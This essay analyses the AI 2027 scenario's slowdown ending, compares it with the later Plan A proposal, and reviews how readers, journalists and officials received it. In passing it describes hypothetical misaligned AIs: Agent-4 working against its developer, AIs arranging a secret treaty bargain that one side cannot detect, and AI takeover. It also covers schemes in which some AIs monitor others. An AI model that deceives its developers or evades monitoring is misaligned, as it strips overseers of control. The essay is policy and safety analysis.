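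Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured the speed of AI research at one company. That is evidence that AIs may soon automate AI research, but it is little evidence about whether they would then quickly surpass experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. Tadepalli also thinks extra compute for experiments probably explains some of the speed-up. If so, the danger may be further off than the team believes, but limiting research compute would slow progress more effectively.

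The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed than the team. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thought AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

### Who could make the companies comply?

The team wrote in August that the US government could already make companies slow down, with almost no preparation. A reader replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that no existing law gives it that power. Congress designed the Defense Production Act, which the President uses in the slowdown ending, to make factories produce more, and the courts have become suspicious of presidents who find new uses for old emergency laws. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules to enforce it would take four to six years, which means 2030 at the earliest, counting from August 2026.

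Other readers replied that Congress took only days to pass laws after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the Covid pandemic. They may be right that Congress can act that fast in an emergency, but someone has to write the bill first. The critic and one of these readers agreed that drafting should start now, a step missing from the team's list of preparations.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the government will probably try to slow AI down at some point, but that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. If nobody works out the details first, policymakers will turn to a flawed version. Dean and Larsen's proposal, published the day before, addresses part of this complaint by specifying what companies would log and what they would have to cut.

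Companies could publish their compute reports without waiting for Congress, but they could also stop publishing them. One reader pointed out that METR had employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company allowed it, and that a company might withdraw such access just when an audit threatened to delay its training. Another compared this with banking, where the law requires banks to let examiners in. Dean and Larsen want penalties for false reports, which would discourage lying, but a company could avoid them by ending the audits and publishing nothing.

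## Which parts of the slowdown ending conflict with what the authors recommend?

The authors reject "many" of the choices in the slowdown ending but don't list them. Their only specific objection is to its optimistic assumptions about alignment, which they made in writing the story and which aren't choices by any character.

Kokotajlo came closer to naming a conflict in his July 2026 interview about Plan A. In the full transcript, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he opposes a world in which one group controls a giant army of AIs and everyone else has weak ones. He worries that even several groups could form an oligarchy, such as "a dozen CEOs and three presidents". That description fits the Oversight Committee well, but Kokotajlo was talking about the real future and didn't mention the committee.

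Readers have to infer the rest by comparing the ending with Plan A, which is only a rough guide to what the authors meant in 2025. The AI Futures Project spent about a year on Plan A, mostly after publishing the disclaimers, and the authors may have changed some of their views. The two stories also start from different positions. In Plan A, companies still need human programmers in 2028, the year before the deal. In AI 2027, AIs are doing nearly all the research by October 2027, and Agent-4 is working against the company. Someone could recommend Plan A and still think that merging the American projects was the best option left by October 2027.

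### Point by point

In the last column of the table, "stated" means the authors have publicly rejected that kind of choice, though not in a comment on the ending. "Implied" means Plan A recommends something incompatible with it. "Inferred" means the conflict depends on how one reads the authors' reasons.

| | Slowdown ending | Plan A | Basis for the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to superintelligence | About 4 months | About 10 years | Stated |
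| Who develops the best AI | One American project with half the world's compute | Many companies in many countries | Stated |
| AI research | Secret | Published, except for model weights | Stated |
| Who controls the AIs | A committee of 10 to 20 people | Many companies and governments, with the public able to check them | Stated |
| Policy towards China | Try to win, then sign a treaty that AIs arranged | Agree first on a deal that people can check | Implied |
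| After AIs match the best experts | Superintelligence within about two months | A pause of about five years | Implied |
| Robot production | As fast as possible | Capped | Implied |
| If a country wants to leave the agreement | The AIs on both sides enforce it anyway | Both sides lose the chips they added under the deal | Inferred |

The delay in the slowdown ending is only four months, from December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending, to April 2028, when Safer-4 arrives. Plan A's delay, from 2030 to 2040, is 30 times as long. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers will probably have to halt several times, but OpenBrain has time to halt only once.

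The amount of alignment work differs even more. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment under Plan A. According to a footnote in AI 2027, OpenBrain has 400,000 copies of Safer-3 in February 2028, thinking at 75 times human speed, which comes to about 30 million researcher-years of thinking a year. Even if they all worked only on alignment, they would need more than 300 years to reach ten billion. Nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so this doesn't prove that OpenBrain did too little, but the authors would like far more.

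The authors also reject the merged project and its secrecy. Axios quotes their call for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo argues that if all the leading companies are in one country, that country can destroy its competitors and has a motive to do it before they catch up. Something like this happens in the slowdown ending, where the American and Chinese AIs spend years planning the coup that removes China's government. One advantage of the merger is that it stops American companies from racing one another, which Plan A would need regulation to do.

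Voters in the story know very little about what the project is doing. In March 2028, the Vice President campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence, and OpenBrain builds a superintelligence the next month. When voters ask in September who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions a group of experts but gives no details.

The committee has some transparency, because its members can all read one another's conversations with the AIs. But this only protects the members from each other, not the public. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about government audits. If only the government can see how a company trains its AIs, a president could secretly order the company to make them loyal to him. Publishing the training methods would let outsiders look for such an order. Kokotajlo would still be "very happy" with independent auditors if full publication proved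 impossible, though he thinks companies or governments might corrupt them.

OpenBrain also releases a model instructed to make people feel better about AI. Plan A calls for banning extremely persuasive AI if it seems close, and for voters to have honest AI advisers. The government in the ending runs a superintelligent surveillance system. Kokotajlo would rather have software that checks someone's data for one specific thing, such as evidence of terrorism, and then deletes itself without revealing anything else.

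### Two chances to make a deal

The late start doesn't explain all of the conflict, because the ending's American leaders have two chances at something like Plan A. They miss the first in December 2027, when talks with China end without a deal. A box in AI 2027 describes how each country could register its advanced chips with the other. The two countries would design monitoring devices together, and inspectors would check the devices for tampering. The AIs in the story think this could work. According to the box, small secret data centres couldn't keep up with large monitored ones, and the authors would give the same answer to cheating in Plan A.

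The second chance for a deal comes two months later, when Safer-3 lists one among the President's options. According to a footnote, Safer-3 isn't certain people could keep control of its successors and thinks more time would reduce the danger. The President decides to race instead. The narration doesn't say he is wrong, but he turns down the kind of agreement that the authors later recommended.

The treaty that follows in July 2028 also relies on chips, but China can't verify the most important part. It can confirm that both sides are replacing their chips, but it can't detect that Consensus-1, the AI running on the new chips, enforces a secret bargain. Under Plan A, inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing, starting while people still understood the AIs.

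Plan A is also easier to undo. Consensus-1 has to enforce the treaty even if people later give it other orders or try to retrain it. Plan A lets a deal fail and tries to make that less dangerous by destroying the new chips.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calls the chips that pile up during a deal "dry tinder" because they would make a later race much faster. Someone who already considers extinction 99% likely has little to lose from a faster race. But someone else might put the risk at 10% because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, and the extra chips could remove that shortage and cause one. This problem doesn't arise in the slowdown ending, where both countries put their new chips straight into the race.

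The authors' reasons suggest that they would object mainly to the treaty's timing and the deception, since people in the ending give up control within months and half of them don't know what they have agreed to. It is less clear that the authors would object merely because nobody can leave the treaty, since Plan A also ends with people giving AIs ultimate control, which they can't take back.

### What the ending has in common with Plan A

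The authors endorse the vote to slow down, and Plan A keeps much of what OpenBrain's researchers do afterwards, such as reading a misaligned model's reasoning and changing its training. Kokotajlo described almost the same method to 80,000 Hours. Developers would contain AIs that were probably still misaligned, and keep changing the AIs' training and studying the results until the AIs became honest. Those AIs would then do most of the remaining research. But OpenBrain gets from Safer-1 to an aligned Safer-2 in about a month, while Kokotajlo would allow "a couple years" and a huge investment for a similar step.

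He doesn't expect even that step to produce a guarantee. The AIs might be honest in every situation researchers had tested and still behave differently in a new one, or make a mistake when designing their successors. In Plan A, they would therefore spend the following years looking for something more reliable, perhaps a new kind of AI whose properties people could prove mathematically. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain instead lets Safer-2 start designing its successor at once.

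In both the slowdown ending and Plan A, readable reasoning makes AI less efficient. OpenBrain's research slows by a factor of 3.5 when it switches to Safer-1, and Kokotajlo uses a factor of five as an example of what developers might have to sacrifice. But OpenBrain accepts the slowdown only until February 2028, when it moves to Safer-3, whose reasoning people can't read. In Plan A, developers keep the reasoning readable and may even redesign their AIs to rely on it more.

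OpenBrain then depends on Safer-2 to monitor Safer-3. Plan A also uses AIs as monitors, but each AI is watched by several others trained by different companies. If one company's training methods had a hidden flaw, the other companies' AIs might not share it. The merged American project has no domestic competitors whose AIs could provide this check, so the concentration of power also weakens its safety work.

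Both plans use chips to enforce an agreement, and neither requires the governments to find every chip.

In April 2025, the authors promised recommendations that would be "quite different" from what AI 2027 depicts. That was accurate for politics, where Plan A differs on who builds AI, how quickly, who can see the research and what to do about China. But it exaggerated the difference in alignment research, where Plan A keeps largely the same methods and mostly adds time and independent checks. These additions could still decide whether the methods work.

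When the podcast's host asked why anyone needed a plan, Kokotajlo said that people will succeed, if at all, by working things out as they go. He compared this to a war, which never follows the plan but which nobody wins without planning. Plan A is therefore partly a way to prepare for muddling through.

### Is the slowdown ending Plan C?

In Plan C, which Kokotajlo calls "burn the lead", the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety. He says this can delay progress by only a few months because China would win if the delay were longer. A footnote in AI 2027 uses nearly the same phrase for the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain "burned their lead" by slowing down for a few months to rebuild.

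The timing is also similar. In the story, AIs overtake the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives 13 months later. For Plan C, Lifland estimates about 1.1 years from automated coding to an AI that could take over. The milestones aren't identical, since an AI might be able to take over before it is fully superintelligent.

In other ways, the ending is closer to Plan B, because the government merges the main American projects and sabotages China's. According to the same footnotes, American cyberattacks and the threat of them are slowing DeepCent by about 25% by December 2027. Plan B is supposed to use the time gained to make AI safer, but the President in the ending mostly uses it to get further ahead, while both countries build robot factories and weapons. Kokotajlo describes that kind of arms race as part of Plan D, the option of racing at nearly full speed.

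Judging from the descriptions, the slowdown ending begins as Plan C, adopts Plan B's methods within a month, and looks more like Plan D from February 2028, though the match can only be approximate. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of Plan A's authors wrote that the short scenarios for plans such as B were less detailed than the main one and ended ambiguously.

In the short scenarios for all three plans, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check whether it is complying, whereas in the slowdown ending they fail because neither side believes checks would work. Kokotajlo expects Plans B, C and D to run into the dangers of superintelligence faster than Plan A, with more secrecy and conflict. If the ending belongs with these plans, the authors would rank it below Plan A and Plan S, the indefinite halt.

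### Would the authors call it a good ending?

In its introduction, AI 2027 calls the slowdown branch "a more hopeful way things could end", but that is a low standard because the other branch ends with almost everyone dead.

In 2026, Kokotajlo listed the five dangers of superintelligence that worry his team most. From least to most serious, they are misuse by terrorists and other weak groups, job loss, World War III, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI. In the slowdown ending, people avoid a catastrophic attack and a war. Americans keep control of their AI, but China loses control of DeepCent-2.

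In the slowdown ending, people who lose their jobs receive a generous income, but AI 2027 calls this generosity "uncharacteristic" of politicians and credits it to Safer-4's advice. Kokotajlo worries that once governments no longer need citizens as workers or soldiers, they will have much less reason to care about them. If he is right, people in the ending are comfortable only as long as whoever controls the AIs wants them to be.

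The concentration of power, second on his list, remains unsolved. Alexander was much harsher about this in July 2026, writing in Astral Codex Ten that a government caught in a sudden intelligence explosion would probably face the outcomes AI 2027 portrays, "oligarchy or extinction". Earlier in the article, he called the oligarchy permanent. In their introduction to the interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox likewise describe AI 2027 as ending in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

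The scenario itself is less certain. Its box on who rules the future gives reasons to expect either of two outcomes:

- **The committee gives up its power.** Some members want to share it, and they can warn Congress or the press if others plot to keep it. The AIs won't act for only one side while the committee is divided, so Congress still has some influence. Control could pass to Congress and eventually to the public.
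- **The committee keeps its power.** Some members have no objection to ruling. Others fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their past crimes if they lost control. The AIs can offer them a safe and bloodless way to stay in charge, perhaps one that still looks democratic.

Alexander's phrase leaves out the first outcome. It fairly describes 2028 and 2029, when a small group controls the AIs, but AI 2027 doesn't say that this has to last. He was also introducing Plan A as the alternative, which gave him a reason to sharpen the contrast, and he noted that the article expressed only his own opinions. His phrase is therefore weak evidence that the whole team now considers the slowdown ending a permanent oligarchy.

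Lifland's estimates support a more moderate view. If every great future avoids a takeover by misaligned AI, his figures imply that about half of the futures without a takeover turn out great under Plan C, compared with about 58% under Plan A. Most of Plan A's advantage in these estimates comes from preventing a takeover. The slowdown ending has already avoided one, so if its world resembles Plan C, it has roughly an even chance of turning out great by Lifland's standard.

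## Did readers and policymakers take the ending as a blueprint?

Some readers took the slowdown ending as advice, but most press coverage treated AI 2027 as a forecast. Officials who mentioned the scenario talked about its dangers, its dates or China. No official seems to have publicly cited the ending's own measures, such as merging the American AI projects, as something to copy.

Some readers might take the ending as a blueprint because they believe its authors recommend it. Others might know that the authors don't, and still want politicians to aim for it. Readers might also reject the ending because they conclude that China would win if America slowed down.

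Support for slowing down is by itself weak evidence that someone took the ending as a blueprint, because the authors also endorse slowing down. Someone who did would also want the rest of the ending: a merger under the Defense Production Act, a small committee in charge of the AIs, and a race against China after a few months' delay.

### Readers who saw a recommendation

The broadest claim comes from a critic arguing with a defender of the scenario on an online forum in 2025. The defender quoted the footnote in which the authors deny mixing prediction with recommendation. The critic replied that people had "broadly received" AI 2027 as a recommendation, whatever the authors intended. The critic's only example was an interview with Vice President JD Vance, which has more to do with China than with the ending.

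The critic's own reading is better evidence. The critic took the story mainly as a version of OpenAI's business plan, because they thought OpenBrain stood for OpenAI, and in the ending the government closes OpenBrain's rivals and lets it absorb their staff and hardware. The critic also complained that the authors wanted company officials to listen a little more to their safety staff, and called this "an incredibly weak ask". This treated a turning point in the plot as a proposal, though the authors hadn't offered it as a remedy.

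Kokotajlo answered readings like this in a remark that the defender quoted, writing that AI 2027 depicts "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists", and not what the team thinks a competent government would do. He and the critic therefore agree that the company gets its way in the story, but disagree about whether the authors approve. The remark goes further than the disclaimers, which don't single out the government for blame. But it describes the whole scenario rather than the slowdown ending in particular, and people who read only the story wouldn't have seen it.

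Another reader, who wanted AI safety researchers to do more advocacy, called AI 2027 "an advocacy document". This reader knew that the authors deny recommending the slowdown, but thought the design undermined that denial. The button for the good ending is green and the one for the bad ending is red, and the story is detailed enough for particular officials, such as the Vice President, to imagine carrying it out. The reader expected people to conclude that the White House should centralise compute and bring in outside oversight.

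Both of those steps come from the slowdown ending, so this is close to saying that the ending works as a blueprint. The comment was partly a compliment, since the reader also praised the team for putting a compelling story first and the supporting research on a second page, and wished more researchers would do the same. But the argument is about the effect the design should have on people, and the reader named no official who had acted on the ending.

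### A future to aim for

One reader asked online what an ordinary person should do if the scenario was right, and offered some "random ideas":

- Keep buying shares in Nvidia and the story's other winners, which had just become cheaper because of new tariffs.
- Move to the United States, because the benefits in the slowdown ending go mainly to Americans.
- Publicise AI 2027, so that politicians apply more pressure to reach the slowdown timeline.

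The first two ideas are bets on a forecast. Only the last treats the ending as a goal, and even there the reader doesn't say that the authors recommend it. A reader who is shown two endings can sensibly prefer this one, since nearly everyone dies in the other.

The authors had invited this kind of thinking by writing in the introduction to AI 2027 that they hope to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". They would also agree with this reader about the vote to slow down. But a campaign for the whole slowdown timeline would include everything that follows the vote, and in April 2025 the scenario contained no better future to campaign for.

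Lifland told AXRP that he had written a separate blog post on what people can do about AI 2027, with recommendations and a reading list.

### How the press described it

Many people learned about AI 2027 from interviews and articles. The team reported in a post about the reaction that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on shows as different as the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's programme.

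Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland for Lawfare, introduced AI 2027 as "a hypothetical narrative" with bold predictions. *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", with a warning below it that losing your job might be the best case. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a January blog post, begins with an AI explosion that leads to human extinction, which happens only in the race ending.

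*Inference* magazine's review of AI 2027 covers both endings and calls them "bad" and "better", in quotation marks. The reviewer recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' apocalyptic beliefs, but doesn't suggest reading it as a policy proposal.

The reviewer also objects to the President's choice of "We win, they lose" in the slowdown ending. The reviewer argues that great powers want stability and would be frightened by anything that undermined nuclear deterrence, and so calls the scene "extremely unrealistic". This criticizes the scene as a forecast, whereas someone who thought the authors were recommending the President's strategy would more naturally have called it reckless.

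These are only a few examples, but none of them presents the slowdown ending as advice. Someone who knew AI 2027 only from such headlines would probably think it predicted doom.

A misunderstanding about the date bothered the authors most. When Filan asked Lifland on AXRP whether people had got the right impression, Lifland said the name had led many to focus on timelines, more than the team had anticipated. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn it wasn't the team's median forecast. He didn't mention anyone taking the slowdown ending as a policy recommendation. The note the authors added to the introduction in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" was also about the date.

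### What Vance said about a pause

Douthat interviewed Vance for the *New York Times* in May 2025, the same month he interviewed Kokotajlo. Vance said he was worried about AI and had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control.

Vance answered that he didn't know, because in an arms race China might not pause when America did. Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

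The forum critic saw this as proof that AI 2027 had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. The critic thought the arms-race thriller overwhelms the safety message, so people come away with a cautionary tale about competition with China.

Another reader called that uncharitable. American policymakers have spent more than a decade competing with China, and they usually respond to a new technology by saying America must win. Given that, this reader thought it was an "immensely positive outcome" for a single piece of writing that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause, and that it was reasonable for him to ask whether China would pause too. The critic replied that if policymakers have to choose between a pause and beating China, the pause "loses 100 times out of 100".

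Vance's earlier statements give the second reader some support. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three months later, he gave Douthat a less dismissive answer. But in Paris he was attacking regulation in general, while Douthat was asking about an emergency. Douthat also raised the idea of a pause himself, and Vance didn't credit AI 2027 with changing his mind. The interview shows that Vance had read the scenario and took the question seriously, but not how much the scenario influenced him.

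Vance's answer is evidence that he didn't take the ending as a blueprint. The slowdown ending offers a reply to his question: the United States can slow down for a few months even if China doesn't, then use its rivals' compute to get back in front. Vance didn't give that reply, though he had a personal reason to remember the ending, since the Vice President in the story wins the 2028 election.

Vance's question suits Plan A much better, because a verified deal would let each government see whether the other had paused. AI 2027 describes such a deal only briefly.

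### Does the story teach that America must not lose?

The blogger Sergey made almost the opposite complaint to the forum critic's in *LessDoom*, a response posted the day after AI 2027 appeared. Sergey thought the endings ignored the main drawback of slowing down, that it makes Chinese companies much more likely to win. Sergey argued that if the authors were serious about an American slowdown, they should write the ending in which China wins and show what happens to everyone else.

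Both complaints have some basis. Fear of China drives most of the decisions in the story, but neither ending shows a slowdown that lets China win.

| What the United States does | What happens next | Where AI 2027 shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | It aligns its AI in time and regains its lead | Slowdown ending |
| Slows down | It fails to align its AI in time | Nowhere |
| Slows down | China overtakes it and stays ahead | Nowhere |
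| Keeps racing | Its AI is misaligned and takes over | Race ending |
| Keeps racing | Its AI turns out to be aligned | Nowhere |

The authors left out a Chinese victory because they considered it unlikely. In their post about the reaction to AI 2027, they acknowledge that many people doubted this, including the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who thought they underestimated China's chance of catching up or overtaking. Their reply, "Why America Wins", which is listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*, explains why they expected America to stay ahead in the near future and what could change that.

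This defence is fair for a forecast but would be weaker for a policy, because a government deciding whether to slow down also has to consider unlikely disasters. Even in the story, OpenBrain only narrowly regains its lead.

However, Sergey's missing ending might not be a victory for China. The forum critic's opponent pointed out that China doesn't slow down in either branch, and that its AI is misaligned in both. If a misaligned Chinese AI won, China would lose as well. A reader who replied to Sergey likewise argued that misaligned AI kills everyone whichever country builds it, so the winner matters only if its AI does what its makers want. This reader also doubted that China wanted to race, and thought American restraint might give China room to slow down.

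The critic found it suspicious that only American AI has any chance of being aligned in the story, so safety and American victory never conflict. The authors have a reason for this, since DeepCent has less compute and feels unable to stop and fix its model. But the critic is right that the story never shows a situation in which the safest choice for the world is to let China lead, or in which a careful China faces a reckless America.

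Taken literally, the plot is a poor argument for racing China, since almost everyone dies in the branch where the United States keeps racing. But readers who already fear China can find plenty in the plot to confirm that fear, such as the theft of Agent-2.

Kokotajlo doesn't draw that lesson himself. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises Kokotajlo's debate with the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026. They disagreed about how soon AI would surpass every human expert, but agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence.

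The authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which could have supplied the missing endings. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases, and that the response was mostly positive, but he was disappointed that so few people had built on it well. Some submitted their own scenarios, but these "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped", so most readers were left with the original two endings.

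### Other officials

A member of the British House of Lords mentioned the risks highlighted by AI 2027 on 22 January 2026, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of Parliament's official record. The peer asked how the government was preparing the country and working with its international partners. The minister answered that Britain had an AI Security Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, and belonged to an international network for evaluating AI. Neither mentioned a merger, an oversight committee or anything else from the slowdown ending.

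In a debate a week later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). A moratorium would rule out the slowdown ending, in which the United States builds superintelligence six months after voting to slow down. Politicians can therefore want a much greater slowdown than the characters in AI 2027 do, so their support for slowing AI is weak evidence of what they think of the ending.

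*The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes an angry reaction from Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date, and Krishnan felt that the original had misled him. His complaint makes sense only if he had treated AI 2027 as a prediction, because a plan wouldn't become dishonest if its authors expected to need it a few years later.

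Members of Congress were also thinking about China independently of AI 2027. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* covers a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where members of both parties insisted that the United States must lead in AI. One compared the technology to a new Cold War and to the Manhattan Project. This supports the reader who argued that AI 2027 didn't create the arms race and couldn't easily persuade officials to abandon it.

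Platformer attributes the Trump administration's increased interest in AI safety in 2026 to a powerful new model. AI 2027 may have helped some officials understand sooner what the model meant, but their public statements don't show how much of their response was due to AI 2027 and how much to the model.

A government could adopt some of the ending's measures without having copied them. It might merge AI companies because it feared spies or wanted the technology for its armed forces. To show that AI 2027 was the source, someone would need a statement or document linking it to the government's decision.

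### Why a disclaimer might fail

Sergey predicted that "most people are going to ignore the disclaimers". One ending leads to abundance and democracy and the other to extinction, and he thought readers would see the first as a serious policy endorsement.

Sergey, the forum critic and the reader who called AI 2027 an advocacy document all noticed the disclaimers, but they worried about how other people would read the ending. They may be right to worry, since people who write long responses probably read more carefully than most. It would take a survey to find out how many ordinary readers missed or misunderstood the disclaimers.

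Even readers who understand the disclaimers see a misleading sample of outcomes. If a slowdown like OpenBrain's worked one time in five, four out of five typical stories about it would end badly. AI 2027 tells only one slowdown story, which ends well, and pairs it with a race that ends in extinction, so readers never see a slowdown fail or a race turn out well.

A simple calculation shows how much this could mislead readers. Someone who considers every success rate for slowdowns equally likely should start with an estimate of 50%. If they then see one randomly chosen slowdown succeed, they should raise the estimate to about 67%. But the authors chose this slowdown because it succeeds, so its success should hardly change the estimate. In the disclaimer, the authors say they don't recommend the path, but they don't show readers the four failures.

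Psychologists have tested whether labeling a story as fiction weakens its influence. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, had people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a young girl in a shopping mall. They told some readers that the story was true and others that it was fiction. The label generally made no difference, but the more absorbed people were, the more their beliefs matched the story, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

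In *Learning Errors from Fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students stories that contained false statements about the world. Warning the students about the errors didn't make them rely on the stories any less in a later test. They learned fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still learned some.

Neither experiment tested a notice that a story isn't a recommendation. Readers of AI 2027 could correctly remember that the authors don't endorse the ending and still come to like it. If the experiments' results apply here, a general notice before or after the story would do little to prevent this. A short note beside each decision might work better, such as one saying that the authors would not merge the companies. The authors gave such a specific verdict only on the vote.

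Some journalists have misreported the AI Futures Project's work despite a clear label. Lifland told AXRP that the front page of the team's later forecasting model initially displayed his numbers, and a label beside the graphs said they were his. Journalists still reported them as Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo is better known. Lifland concluded that it was better to display Kokotajlo's numbers. This solved the problem because it no longer mattered much whether people read the label.

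### How the authors labelled Plan A

The authors say they called their next scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation. In the announcement, the AI Futures Project wrote that it had now "tried out both forecasting and planning", which places AI 2027 on the forecasting side.

Lifland had made the same distinction before Plan A came out. On AXRP, he called AI 2027 predictive and the coming scenario "at least partially" prescriptive, since the US government in it would act as the team hoped. Filan suggested that the slowdown ending forecast what governments would do but was wishful about alignment. The new scenario, he suggested, would be wishful about governments but realistic about alignment. Lifland thought that was a good way to put it. He said that in the slowdown ending "we barely got by", and there might still be a large concentration of power. The new scenario, he said, would show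 what the team thought was needed for a very high chance of success.

On the AI Futures Project's Plan A website, the six authors write that in AI 2027 they predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", and that Plan A is what should happen instead. Alexander's similar remark about "oligarchy or extinction" expressed only his own opinion. Because this statement appears under all six names, it is much stronger evidence that the team now counts the slowdown ending as a bad outcome.

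It is also more definite than AI 2027, where the committee might still hand power to Congress and the public. Someone who first heard of the slowdown ending from that sentence probably wouldn't want it as a goal. But people who go straight to the AI 2027 website find the more hopeful version.

Journalists described Plan A, but not AI 2027, as a recommendation. Axios called AI 2027 a report "predicting dire outcomes" and Plan A a "new prescription". Frazier, who had introduced AI 2027 as a hypothetical narrative, presented Plan A on Lawfare as Kokotajlo's "policy recommendation". The title may not fully explain the difference, because Plan A also contains far more policy. Still, a journalist can hardly mention Plan A without telling people that it is a plan, but can describe both endings of AI 2027 without opening the box that says the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.
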